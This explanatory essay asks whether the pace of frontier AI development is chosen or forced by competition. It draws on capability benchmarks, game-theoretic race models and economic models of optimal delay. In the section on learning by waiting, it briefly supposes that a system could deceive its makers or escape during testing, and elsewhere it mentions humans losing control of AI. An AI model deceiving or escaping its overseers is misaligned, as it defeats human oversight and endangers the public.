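# Is the pace of AI development chosen, or forced by competition?

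## What the pace of AI development is, and what it would mean to choose it

The pace of AI development is the rate at which the capabilities of the best AI systems improve. Frontier developers set it most directly. These are the companies that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Calls to slow the pace go back at least to 2023, and in 2026 they began to come from inside the companies. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up.

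So some of the people who set the pace were asking for a slower one. The employees said that every company and every country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. If that fully explains the pace, nobody is choosing it, and appeals to any one company's conscience are useless. Yet *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. Both claims can be partly true. Judging how far each one holds requires a clear idea of what is moving fast, who controls it, and what "forced" means.

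### Capability, release and adoption

Much of the public argument conflates three speeds. The speed of capability is how fast the abilities of the best system grow, whether or not anyone outside its maker can use it. The speed of release is how fast companies make new systems available to customers. The speed of adoption is how fast people and firms start using them.

The way companies make AI systems creates a gap between capability and release. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, a model learns from a very large body of data. This can take months and tens of thousands of specialised chips, according to The Decoder's 2024 article *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*. The company then trains the model further and tests its safety before deciding whether to sell it, and sometimes it decides not to. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining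 as we know it*, also from 2024, reported a claim by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic had finished a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, but kept it back and used it to produce training data for a smaller model that it did sell. Amodei would say publicly only that the large model would arrive at some point, so the claim rests on SemiAnalysis. If the claim is right, capability kept rising while customers saw a delay.

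The same difference appeared in the responses to Amodei's September essay, which had asked for slower development of AI capabilities. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who owns the rival developer xAI, endorsed the essay and then added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would slow only their release.

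Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October that near-daily use of AI had more than doubled. Use could keep growing for years even without new models. A law that delayed releases might have little effect on adoption and none on capability. From here on, "pace" means how fast AI capability advances.

### How fast, and by what measure

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks (standard tests that a program can grade) into a single measure of capability. One benchmark is not enough, because models soon score close to 100 per cent on it, after which it is little use for comparing them. Epoch infers how hard each benchmark is from the models that have results on several of them. It then fits an S-shaped curve for each benchmark, linking a model's place on the index to its expected score. This lets Epoch place two models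 on the same scale even if they have no test in common.

The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, released in August 2025. Only differences between models' scores and changes in the slope are meaningful.

Epoch AI calculates that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering), compared with 6 points a year for models without that feature. Another Epoch AI analysis, which split the data at April 2024, found a rise of about 8 points a year before that date and about 15 after. When the index was new, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of task a model could complete, measured by the time the task takes a person. At that rate, 14 points is nearly three doublings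 a year. More recently, the trend has, if anything, steepened. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174, above what the earlier trend predicted.

The index is an imprecise way to judge whether anybody has slowed down. Epoch's 90 per cent interval for Claude Fable 5, the record holder of June 2026, runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which is more than five months of progress at the current rate. A six-week delay, such as the one Anthropic announced for its next pretraining run, would mean about 1.6 points of lost progress, which is too little to detect. The values also shift whenever Epoch refits its statistical model to new data, very specialised systems score low however good they are in their own field, and developers can tune their models to the tests.

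Progress on benchmarks may also differ from progress at real work. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* acknowledges that benchmarks can neglect many smaller but economically valuable fields. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data that OpenAI published about its staff's use of AI to argue that the length of real research tasks a model completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from benchmarks had implied. His evidence comes mostly from OpenAI and Google, because Anthropic has not published comparable detail.

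METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found evidence pointing the other way when it investigated how much Anthropic's own AI speeds up the company's research. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, capability at Anthropic is now advancing about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz grants that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump and otherwise no change of speed. The acceleration appears when METR includes unreleased models. Naam and METR measure different things, so both may be right. But METR's finding matters for anyone who wants to choose the pace, because outsiders mostly see how fast models are released.

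### Who controls the inputs

AI capability comes from computing power, better algorithms, skilled staff and, increasingly, AI systems that help with the research. Different people control each of these.

Computing power is the input a single developer controls least. A developer decides how many chips to order and what to run on them, but manufacturers decide how many exist, investors and cloud companies decide who can afford them, and governments decide where they may be sold. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Since 2022, about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. With so much of it inside its borders, the US government can influence the pace of AI development in a way that no company can.

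Algorithms are harder for anyone to control. A company's researchers choose what to work on, but they can't stop others from finding the same method. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024. By January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had one, R1, that scored higher on Epoch's index than the smaller of OpenAI's September models. Progress also depends on more than a few big ideas that a company could keep secret. Amodei said in 2024 that a lot of it comes down to dull technical detail, such as software development and making models run faster.

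Staff are the input a company can redirect by giving an order. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees from model training to safety and security in 2026, then began to move more than 100 others. Employees also have some power, because they can leave and rivals compete to hire them. Amodei says that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, those companies soon take more interest in it.

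AI-assisted research is the newest input. Taken to its limit, it becomes recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Scientific American reported Anthropic's claim that its model Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code the company merges into its systems, and that its engineers ship around eight times as much code per quarter as a few years ago. These are the company's own figures, and volume of code is a poor measure of progress. Anthropic also described full recursive self-improvement as "not inevitable", and each developer decides how much of its research to hand over to AI. Unlike the other inputs, this one compounds. If a better model speeds up the work on its successor, a company that holds back this year may fall further behind next year, and its disadvantage grows the longer a rival does not hold back too.

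### Two questions in place of one

The pace of AI development can be partly chosen and partly forced, because most decisions to go fast rest on several reasons, only some of which involve rivals. In November Amodei gave three reasons for rejecting a halt to AI development: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and the technology can be built safely. If every rival stopped, the first reason would no longer apply, but the other two still would. Those two are judgments that another person running Anthropic might not share.

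The pace of AI development is chosen to the extent that different people in the same position would decide otherwise, and forced by competition to the extent that the same people would go slower if their rivals did. It can be both, since a chief executive may be under heavy competitive pressure and still be going faster than a more cautious successor would under the same pressure. It can also be neither, as when a company would train a larger model but can't get the chips.

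What people say about the second question is weak evidence, because a company risks little by announcing that it would slow down if everyone did. The leaders might even benefit from a joint slowdown. David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, a smaller developer, argued in WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) that if the whole industry froze, whoever had the strongest model would dominate the market. Bellamy has an interest too, since he puts his institute's model about six months behind the leaders. Still, he has a point, because a company can want a joint slowdown out of fear of the technology, a wish to keep its lead, or both.

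The answers also depend on who is deciding. A company competes with other companies, and a state with other states. A state can relieve the pressure among its own companies by binding them all, but it remains under pressure itself. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* notes that President Trump rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China. All developers taken together have no rival, so any pressure they feel comes from one another. Amodei admits his company's share in this when he writes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". The difficulty for developers as a group is instead that nobody is in a position to decide for everyone.

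### A two-player example

Game theory shows how two developers can both want to slow down and still both race. Suppose developers A and B each decide once whether to slow or race, without seeing the other's decision. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

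If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by slowing and 2 by racing. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, though each would get 3 if both slowed. This situation is called a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual racing is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices in which no party gains by changing its own choice alone.

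With these numbers, A would not go slower if its rival B did, because A would take the 4 instead. A would slow down only under a deal that bound them both and that neither could break. A developer in this position can sincerely sign such a deal and still have a strong incentive to cheat on it.

The lone racer's payoff of 4 may be too high, because it assumes that the racer wins something worth having. Katja Grace, an AI researcher who surveys others in the field, disputed this assumption in TIME in 2023. She argued that one side can get ahead and win an ordinary arms race, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself. She compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where one person sprints for fear that somebody else will, and may drop everyone in the water. If racing endangers the racer too, the lone racer's payoff should be lower, say 2.5, with the other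 payoffs unchanged.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
| **A races** | 2.5, 1 | 2, 2 |

A still does better to race if B races (2 against 1), but now does better to slow if B slows (3 against 2.5). This is an assurance game, in which each developer prefers to slow down if it can trust the other to do the same. Both slowing and both racing are stable outcomes, because neither developer gains by changing course alone. The same two developers could therefore end up in either one without any change in their preferences.

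Let *p* be the probability, in A's estimate, that B will slow. On average, slowing is then worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, to A, and racing is worth 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 0.5*p*. Slowing is worth more when *p* is more than two-thirds. That is a lot of trust to expect between competitors, and the trust required rises with the number of rivals. If A faced four rivals acting independently, any one of whom could spoil the outcome by racing, it would have to be about 90 per cent sure that each would slow.

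If the lone racer's payoff is above 3, the value of slowing together, the developers need enforcement, because each would race even if it trusted the other to go slowly. If the payoff is below 3, they need assurance that the other will go slowly too, and reliable information about what the other is doing may be enough. Grace suggests that the best move could even be to go slowly whatever others do. That would also require a shared race to be so dangerous that its payoff is lower than the 1 a developer gets for being left behind. This is harder to establish than it sounds, because a disaster caused by the racer would also harm the developer that went slowly, so the payoff for being left behind has to be lowered as well.

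All of these payoffs depend on beliefs about how dangerous the technology is and values about what counts as winning. It may not matter much to most people whether Meta beats Microsoft, as Grace's essay in TIME points out, but it can matter a great deal to researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune. One person in A's position might put the lone racer's payoff at 4, while another with the same rivals and the same chips might put it at 2.5. Given those payoffs, the first person will correctly describe the race as forced.

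## Why a wise society might go slowly, and what waiting costs

In the two-developer example, each developer got a higher payoff when both slowed down than when both raced. That assumption needs a defence, because if a slower pace makes nobody safer, the developers lose nothing by racing, and it hardly matters whether they chose to race or competition forced them to.

At least one frontier developer seems to accept the assumption. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the character and values it wants its model Claude to have, Anthropic writes that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably develop such systems differently, with more caution, less commercial pressure and more thought about whether AI systems themselves matter morally. Better coordination would reduce the pressure on a civilization, whereas greater wisdom would change the speed it chose even if the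 pressure stayed the same. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the difference would come from each.

Anthropic, a company in the race, wrote this in a passage about its duties towards Claude. It calls its strategy a bet that taking part in AI development is better than abstaining, and it says that a "nonideal environment" of competition, limited time and immature science shapes its efforts. The statement is partly a confession, which makes it more believable, and partly an excuse, because it attributes much of Anthropic's haste to outside causes, though the company also says that it takes full responsibility for its actions. Anthropic also gives no argument to support the statement. The arguments for caution come mostly from philosophers and economists, and each argument faces a serious objection.

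### Mistakes that nobody can undo

People correct most technological mistakes after making them, as when a carmaker recalls a faulty model or a regulator withdraws a drug. Caution matters more when a mistake can't be corrected. Aguirre (2024), in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, argued that building AI that is better than people at cognitive work in general could be irreversible, because people would probably lose control of it. He wanted governments to set hard limits on the computing power for training and running a model, and to keep AI below that threshold for now and perhaps permanently.

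The risk of harm that can't be undone can justify waiting, even when adopting a technology at once is a good bet. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a technology is worth 10 if it proves safe and −20 if it proves harmful, and the chance of harm is one in four. Adopting it now is worth 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 20, or 2.5, which is better than never adopting it. But suppose waiting a year would reveal whether the technology is safe and reduce its benefit from 10 to 9. Society would then adopt it only if it was safe, so waiting is worth 0.75 × 9, or 6.75. If society could instead undo the harm quickly, at a loss of only 2, adopting now would be worth 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 2, or 7, which is slightly better than waiting.

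The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman reached a more general result of this kind in 2023. According to Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), they showed that it can be best to delay adopting a technology with large benefits and large harms if the harms are somewhat irreversible.

Delay also has irreversible costs. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that 170,000 people die every day, and that AI far beyond human ability might cure much of what kills them. He compares building such a system to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal, whereas other writers compare it to Russian roulette. A patient who postpones the surgery may get a better surgeon, but may also die while waiting.

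At most, delay costs 170,000 lives a day, a number that assumes AI would prevent every death. Aguirre would put it much lower. He claims that humanity can get nearly all the benefits it really wants from AI systems that stay below his threshold, in which case stopping there would sacrifice few lives. But he set the threshold not far beyond the best systems of early 2024, which developers have since far surpassed, and nobody knows whether systems below it could have defeated cancer or ageing. Extinction also differs in extent from the deaths during a delay, because it would kill everyone alive and prevent all future generations. How much that difference matters is a question of values, and most of the argument about timing depends on the answer.

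### What people can learn by waiting

In the invented example, waiting a year revealed whether the technology was safe. The argument works only if delay produces this kind of knowledge, and Amodei's case for pacing relies on it doing so. But how much researchers learn in a year depends on what is available for them to study.

Bostrom divides the future into the periods before and after developers can build AI with general human-level abilities. He assumes that safety research makes moderate progress in the first period, when researchers have only weaker systems and theory to work with. Once the real system exists, they can test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to help them, so he assumes very rapid progress for some weeks or months, then slower but still fast progress for perhaps a year. Progress then returns to roughly its earlier rate for several years, followed by a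 long period of very slow progress on the remaining problems. On these assumptions, a year of delay now adds less safety than a year of delay just before launch. Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some of his scenarios, it is best to speed through the first period to reach the more productive one sooner.

He also considers a developer who doesn't know how dangerous the system is. The initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1 and 99 per cent. The developer runs a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the chance of failing the test equals the remaining risk. The best plan is to launch early after a run of passes and keep working after a run of failures. These tests identify clearly terrible systems, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one.

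Bostrom assumes the burst of progress and has no measurements to support it. His model also places all the danger at launch. If a system could deceive its makers or escape during testing, building it sooner would bring the danger forward along with the knowledge. The plan also needs a developer who is free to stop at the most valuable moment, with a finished system in hand and rivals close behind. Bostrom thinks that when such a system becomes possible depends largely on how hard it is to build and on investment that competition currently drives. In some scenarios, he thinks, the final pause may be more a matter of deliberate choice. But competitive pressure could also be strongest at that point, since the commercial reward for launching is greatest then.

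A pause can also make the next stage more dangerous. In one case Bostrom lists, governments stop AI development while chips and algorithms keep improving. When the pause ends, developers can use all of that progress, and capability jumps. Researchers call the unused potential an overhang. At the recent growth rate of 2.5 times a year, manufacturers would after three years be adding nearly 16 times as much AI computing capacity each quarter as at the start. Society would also have had no practice living with the intermediate systems.

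That calculation probably exaggerates the jump, because a pause would also remove much of the reason to buy chips. Investors pay for data centres because they expect somebody to train and run larger models in them. The overhang would be largest after a short pause with a known end date, since buyers would keep ordering chips to prepare for the restart. It would be smaller under a rule that also limited hardware, but such a rule would have to cover much more of the economy.

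### Slow institutions and other dangers

Laws, professional standards and international agreements take years to change. Writers who worry about this say that technology gives people power faster than it gives them the judgment to use it. Brian Tomasik's essay *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2013) illustrates this with a thought experiment in which people in the Middle Ages develop technology so fast that they are about to build general AI. Their institutions would have improved quickly too, but they would have lacked the centuries of political and moral learning that followed, and would have made worse decisions.

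Faster growth might speed up moral and political learning too, so Tomasik looks at how much wisdom a society has when it reaches a given level of technology. Suppose institutions improve by two units a year in a fast-growing world that reaches powerful AI in 10 years, and by one unit a year in a slow-growing world that takes 30. When powerful AI arrives, the fast world has gained 20 units and the slow world 30, so the slow world is better prepared.

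The extra years might not go well. Tomasik concedes that conditions may be fairly good now and could get worse, for example through another Cold War. Economic growth may also make cooperation easier, because people who are all getting richer have less reason to fight over shares. He is unsure whether faster growth is good or bad, and notes that AI progress may be only loosely tied to it; for example, a war could slow the economy but speed up military AI.

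Other dangers continue while AI development is delayed. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) object to economic models in which standing still is perfectly safe, because a society that stops developing remains exposed to any risky technology that already exists. They distinguish state risk from transition risk. State risk comes from remaining in a dangerous condition, such as a world with nuclear weapons and no reliable protection against them. Transition risk comes from taking a dangerous step, such as running a new kind of experiment.

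Faster progress reduces state risk, the danger of remaining at a given level of technology, but it does not necessarily change the risk from experiments. Suppose life at the present level of technology carries a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year until a later invention removes the danger. The total risk is 9.5 per cent if the invention takes 100 years and 4.9 per cent if it takes 50. Now suppose the path also includes ten experiments, each with a 1 per cent chance of disaster. Their combined risk is 9.6 per cent whether they are completed in ten years or in five. In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe this second pattern and an exception to it. If danger rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, haste adds risk. For instance, if two experiments carried a combined risk of 3 per cent when done in one year, but 2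 per cent when done in separate years, finishing all ten in five years would raise the total from 9.6 to 14 per cent. Even so, they say, the growth rate that minimises risk stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a second reason for speed. As people get richer, they are willing to give up more consumption for safety, so risk may rise with development at first and then fall. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, and faster growth brings the decline in risk sooner. The 2024 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* concludes that acceleration typically raises total risk only if policy fails badly enough or acceleration itself adds to the danger.

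This is a strong argument against halting technology in general, but a much weaker one for developing AI quickly. In the 2024 version, all sectors accelerate together, including protective technology, whereas speeding up AI alone could leave protection behind. The second reason also assumes that somebody can turn the desire for safety into spending on it. In a race, each developer may want more safety but be unwilling to pay for it alone. AI may also be the exception the paper allows for, since developers add to the danger when they train the next model before anyone understands the last one.

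### Protection first, and the power to enforce it

The argument from other dangers may be a reason to change the order of inventions rather than slow technology overall. Bostrom introduced the term "differential technological development" in the early 2000s for this policy of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. For example, a country could fund vaccines and disease monitoring before tools for altering viruses. The policy can work only if inventions can arrive in more than one order, which technological determinists deny.

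Tomasik adopts a proposal by the researchers Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon that work on AI safety should outpace work on AI capabilities. He would extend it beyond engineering to social science, philosophy and institutions for cooperation. He thinks this would benefit people with very different aims, because in a race each team has to build whatever wins, even if it would have built something much better with more time.

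Protective work is hard to separate from dangerous work. Better forecasting would help governments prepare for AI, but it would also speed up technology, as Tomasik admits. Safety research can even encourage risk-taking. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, calculated that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept still larger risks. He concluded that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a developer would launch a system at a 10 per cent risk but not at 40. Safety research that cuts the risk from 40 to 10 per cent makes the system safer but also leads the developer to launch it.

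Tomasik writes that if careful people stop to think while others keep chasing fast breakthroughs, careful thought has less chance of winning, so he wants restraint across all countries. The most ambitious proposal of this kind is the "long reflection" that the philosopher Toby Ord described in *The Precipice* (2020). Humanity would first bring the risk of its own destruction down to a low and stable level, then work out what future it wants before doing anything it couldn't reverse. Ord's proposal doesn't settle how fast AI should advance today, because advanced AI might help humanity reach safety or might destroy its chance of doing so. But even if engineers solved every technical problem, the proposal would still give a reason for patience, because people don't yet know what they would want such powerful technology to do.

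A long reflection needs everyone to hold back, including people who already feel certain about what they want. Somebody would have to detect and stop anyone who didn't. Bostrom warns that a strong apparatus for enforcing a pause could push the future toward totalitarianism. A strictly enforced worldwide ban could also become permanent, since no country would still be developing AI. If enforcement were weak, AI work would continue in secret programmes and in the least cooperative states, and an exemption for national security would shift it from civilian laboratories to armies.

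Longer delays tend to need more power behind them. In the mildest case Bostrom considers, a leading developer uses up its own lead on extra precautions. This requires no new authority, and the pause ends when a competitor catches up. He adds that it is unclear who is ahead, and that any lead is only a few months. A pause of several years would need governments. This doesn't refute the case for waiting, but the case against a long delay includes the risk of creating an institution that could enforce one.

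### How long to wait: an example

A small model shows how these considerations combine. Suppose that building powerful AI today would carry a 20 per cent risk of disaster, and that each year of waiting cuts the remaining risk by a fifth. After one year it is 16 per cent, after two years 12.8 per cent, and so on. Give safe AI today a value of 100 and a disaster a value of zero, and let each year of waiting remove a fixed share *c* of the value. Building after *t* years is then worth

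100 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.8^*t*) × (1 − *c*)^*t*.

The first bracket is the chance of avoiding disaster, which rises the longer society waits, and the second is the share of the value that remains, which falls over the same period. Building at once is always worth 80.

| Cost of each year's wait | Best delay | Risk of disaster when built | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 17 years | 0.5% | 97.9 |
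| 1% | 7 years | 4.2% | 89.3 |
| 3% | 2 years | 12.8% | 82.0 |
| 5% | none | 20% | 80.0 |

Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it raises the chance of success by a larger percentage than it reduces the value of success. The first year raises the chance from 80 to 84 per cent, a relative gain of 5 per cent. If each year of delay also reduces the value of success by 5 per cent, waiting a year lowers the expected value slightly, from 80 to 79.8 per cent of the value of immediate success, so it is better to build at once. If each year reduces the value by only 1 per cent, it is worth waiting seven years. An eighth would raise the chance of success only from 95.8 to 96.6 per cent, a relative gain of about 0.9 per cent, which is less than the 1 per cent lost.

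Underestimating or overestimating the annual loss from waiting can lead to a much worse result. Somebody who waits seven years because they think the loss is 1 per cent a year, when it is really 5, ends up with 67 instead of the 80 they would get by building at once. If the loss is really 0.1 per cent, building at once still gives 80, but waiting would give nearly 98.

The best delay is longest when safety progress is neither very fast nor very slow. With the cost still at 1 per cent a year, the best delay is four years if the risk halves every year, because the work is soon done. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is eight years. If it falls by a twentieth, the best delay is four years again, and if it falls by only a fiftieth, waiting isn't worthwhile. Bostrom finds the same pattern in his own model. People who think safety research is hopeless should therefore want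 either no pause or a permanent ban, depending on how large they think the risk is.

The best delay also depends on the starting risk. With a cost of 1 per cent and the original rate of progress, it is one year if the starting risk is 5 per cent and eleven years if the starting risk is 50 per cent. If half of the original 20 per cent risk comes from causes that research cannot remove, such as deliberate misuse, the best delay falls from seven years to four.

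### Whose losses count

The annual loss from waiting depends partly on facts about deaths and other dangers, and partly on a judgment about whose losses to include. Bostrom has worked through both ends of the range, more than twenty years apart, and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated that if humanity could settle the surrounding group of galaxies, each second of delay would forgo more than ten trillion potential lives, even if the settlers were all ordinary biological humans. That loss is a strong reason to hurry, but even a long delay would forgo only a tiny fraction of what extinction would, because galaxies last for billions of years and the delays that anyone today could cause last for years or decades. Bostrom concluded that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

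At that exchange rate, each year of delay loses about one-billionth of the total value. In the delay example, the best delay is then 79 years, by which time the remaining risk is less than one in 200 million. So even someone who fully accepts the argument need not want to wait millions of years, and should stop waiting once safety research has almost no risk left to remove. The result depends on counting people who don't yet exist and on not discounting their lives for being far in the future.

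Bostrom noted in the same essay that the answer changes on a person-affecting view, which holds that human extinction is bad for the people it harms, but not because potential people never come to exist. Advanced technology could save people alive today from old age only if it arrived soon, so anyone who holds this view has to weigh speed against safety.

His 2026 paper develops that second view. He assumes that people now have 40 years left to live on average, and that if advanced AI goes well, medicine will keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Building AI immediately, rather than never, then raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, where *x* is the risk that AI kills everyone. This is true for any risk below 97 per cent. The cut-off is so high almost entirely because of the 1,400-year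 figure. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the cut-off would fall to 33 per cent.

When waiting can reduce the risk, Bostrom's formula for the best delay is

*t** = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

Here *p*₀ is the risk today and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly chance of death is *m*₀ (1 in 40) without advanced AI and *m*₁ (1 in 1,400) with it. A risk of 20 per cent that falls by a fifth each year gives a delay of about 3.2 years. Discounting future years of life by 3 per cent a year raises the delay only to about 3.7 years. With the same safety progress and no discounting, any starting risk below about 10 per cent would justify building at once.

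The model favours speed by assuming that everyone has a constant 1-in-40 chance of dying each year. In a world of 8 billion people, that would mean about 200 million deaths a year. The real figure, at 170,000 a day, is about 62 million, or 0.8 per cent of the population. The death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, so the constant rate overstates the harm from the first years of delay and understates the harm from later ones. In the delay example, reducing the annual loss from 2.5 to 0.8 per cent lengthens the best delay from three years to eight.

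Critics of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* mostly objected to its choice of what to count. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom read the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he called abhorrent in present circumstances. On the online forum LessWrong, one commenter expected people to quote the paper's surgery comparison as general support for acceleration, although the calculation sets aside most of the moral and practical problems. Others objected that people alive today also care about their children and about the world not ending. Bostrom suggests that family ties may roughly cancel out, because people love their parents and grandparents as well as their children, but this covers only relatives who are already alive. The calculation omits the reason for caution that people have if they want humanity to continue after their own death.

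*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* shows what follows if only the interests of living people count. Few people think only those interests matter, but most give them some weight. When he introduced the paper online, Bostrom explained that he had also planned to analyse the question from the standpoint of humanity's long-term survival, but had set that part aside for length.

Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks how much risk economic growth alone could justify. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction for each year of use. Society can stop at any time and keep the consumption level it has reached, so each year it weighs further growth against the risk that everyone dies. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times the average person's yearly consumption of $40,000. This multiple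 rises as people get richer, and society should stop using AI when it reaches 10, the ratio of the growth rate to the extinction risk.

How soon this happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption falls as people get richer. If the benefit rises with the logarithm of consumption, doubling somebody's income is worth as much to a rich person as to a poor one. Society should then use AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the benefit of extra consumption falls faster, as many economists assume, there is an upper limit to how good wealth can make a life. With the next value Jones tries, society stops after four and a half years, with 57 per cent more consumption and a 4 per cent risk of extinction. If the annual risk is 2 per cent, society should never start in either case, because the ratio is then 5 and the value of a year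 of life is already 6.

Jones says the risk figures in *The AI Dilemma* (2024) are made up, and he uses the model only to show which assumptions matter. The model leaves out safety research, so it addresses how much danger to accept but not when to accept it. Counting future generations doesn't change its result, because they gain from growth and lose from extinction in the same proportion as people alive now. In *Astronomical Waste*, by contrast, future generations are a strong reason for caution, because the good future is still available after a delay. Jones's results favor caution, with one important exception for AI that makes people live longer. The value of extra years of life falls more slowly than the value of extra consumption, so longer lives can justify large risks, much as they do in Bostrom's model.

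Different people therefore have good reasons to want different speeds. By Jones's reasoning, poor people should accept more risk than rich people, because extra income matters more to them. Bostrom adds that the old and the sick also have reason to accept more risk, because they may not live to benefit if AI arrives late, while the young and comfortable have more to lose and can wait. The executives and investors of a few companies have more direct influence on the pace than any of these groups, and anyone who takes part in a successful launch may gain profit and glory that the public doesn't share. Given their own interests, they could sensibly prefer a faster pace than the people who would bear most of the risk.

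## Whether the order and timing of inventions are fixed in advance

Executives, investors and the public may want AI to develop at different speeds, but their preferences matter only if somebody can change the speed. Technological determinists doubt that anybody can. They hold that technologies arrive in roughly the same order and form whatever people decide, because each one depends on earlier ones and because societies want the same advantages. On this view, a cautious society and a reckless one would eventually build the same machines. Determinists mostly leave open whether both would build them in the same year.

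### One path, no timetable

The economist Robert Heilbroner, in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), argued that the technology of production follows one main path, and that no society could reach the steam mill without first passing through the hand mill, or nuclear power without first mastering electricity. He gave three pieces of evidence. Separate inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time. Most advances are small steps, so nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500. Scientists can predict in general terms what technology will be able to do 25 or even 50 years ahead.

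Heilbroner explained the sequence of inventions by two constraints, what people know and what they can make. Hero of Alexandria built a small steam engine in ancient times, but only as a toy. A useful engine needed large, accurately cast iron cylinders, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton still struggled to fit the piston to the cylinder. Other industries had to develop first, which required a slow build-up of capital.

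Heilbroner denied that anyone could draw up "future timetables" of discovery, and he thought society affected which technologies caught on. For example, interchangeable parts appeared first in France and then independently in England, but failed in both for lack of government interest or a market. They succeeded in the United States, where the government supported them and labour was expensive. He concluded that determinism was a problem of one historical period, in which markets and science had sped up technical change before anyone had built institutions to control it.

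Heilbroner argued in a later essay, published in the historian Merritt Roe Smith's collection *Does Technology Drive History?* (1994), that capitalism creates an "economic force field" that guides how people apply technology. This makes technology's path easier to explain in nineteenth-century America than in ancient China or Rome. So even Heilbroner's determinism depends on institutions, which can change. According to Smith, historians who look closely at where technologies come from generally see them as social products that democracies can control.

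### What simultaneous invention proves

The most striking evidence for determinism is that inventors repeatedly come up with the same thing independently. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) describes three cases. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each discovered how to make aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing an electric current through it. Hans von Ohain reportedly ran his first jet engine in Germany in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran his in Britain in April. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers at the patent office for nearly identical telephones. The sociologist Robert Merton thought that such multiple discoveries were the normal pattern in science, and that discoveries made only once were what needed explaining.

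These cases show that individual inventors are often replaceable. If Whittle had never worked on jet engines, von Ohain's engine would still have run in March 1937. But the cases don't show what would have happened if everybody had tried less hard.

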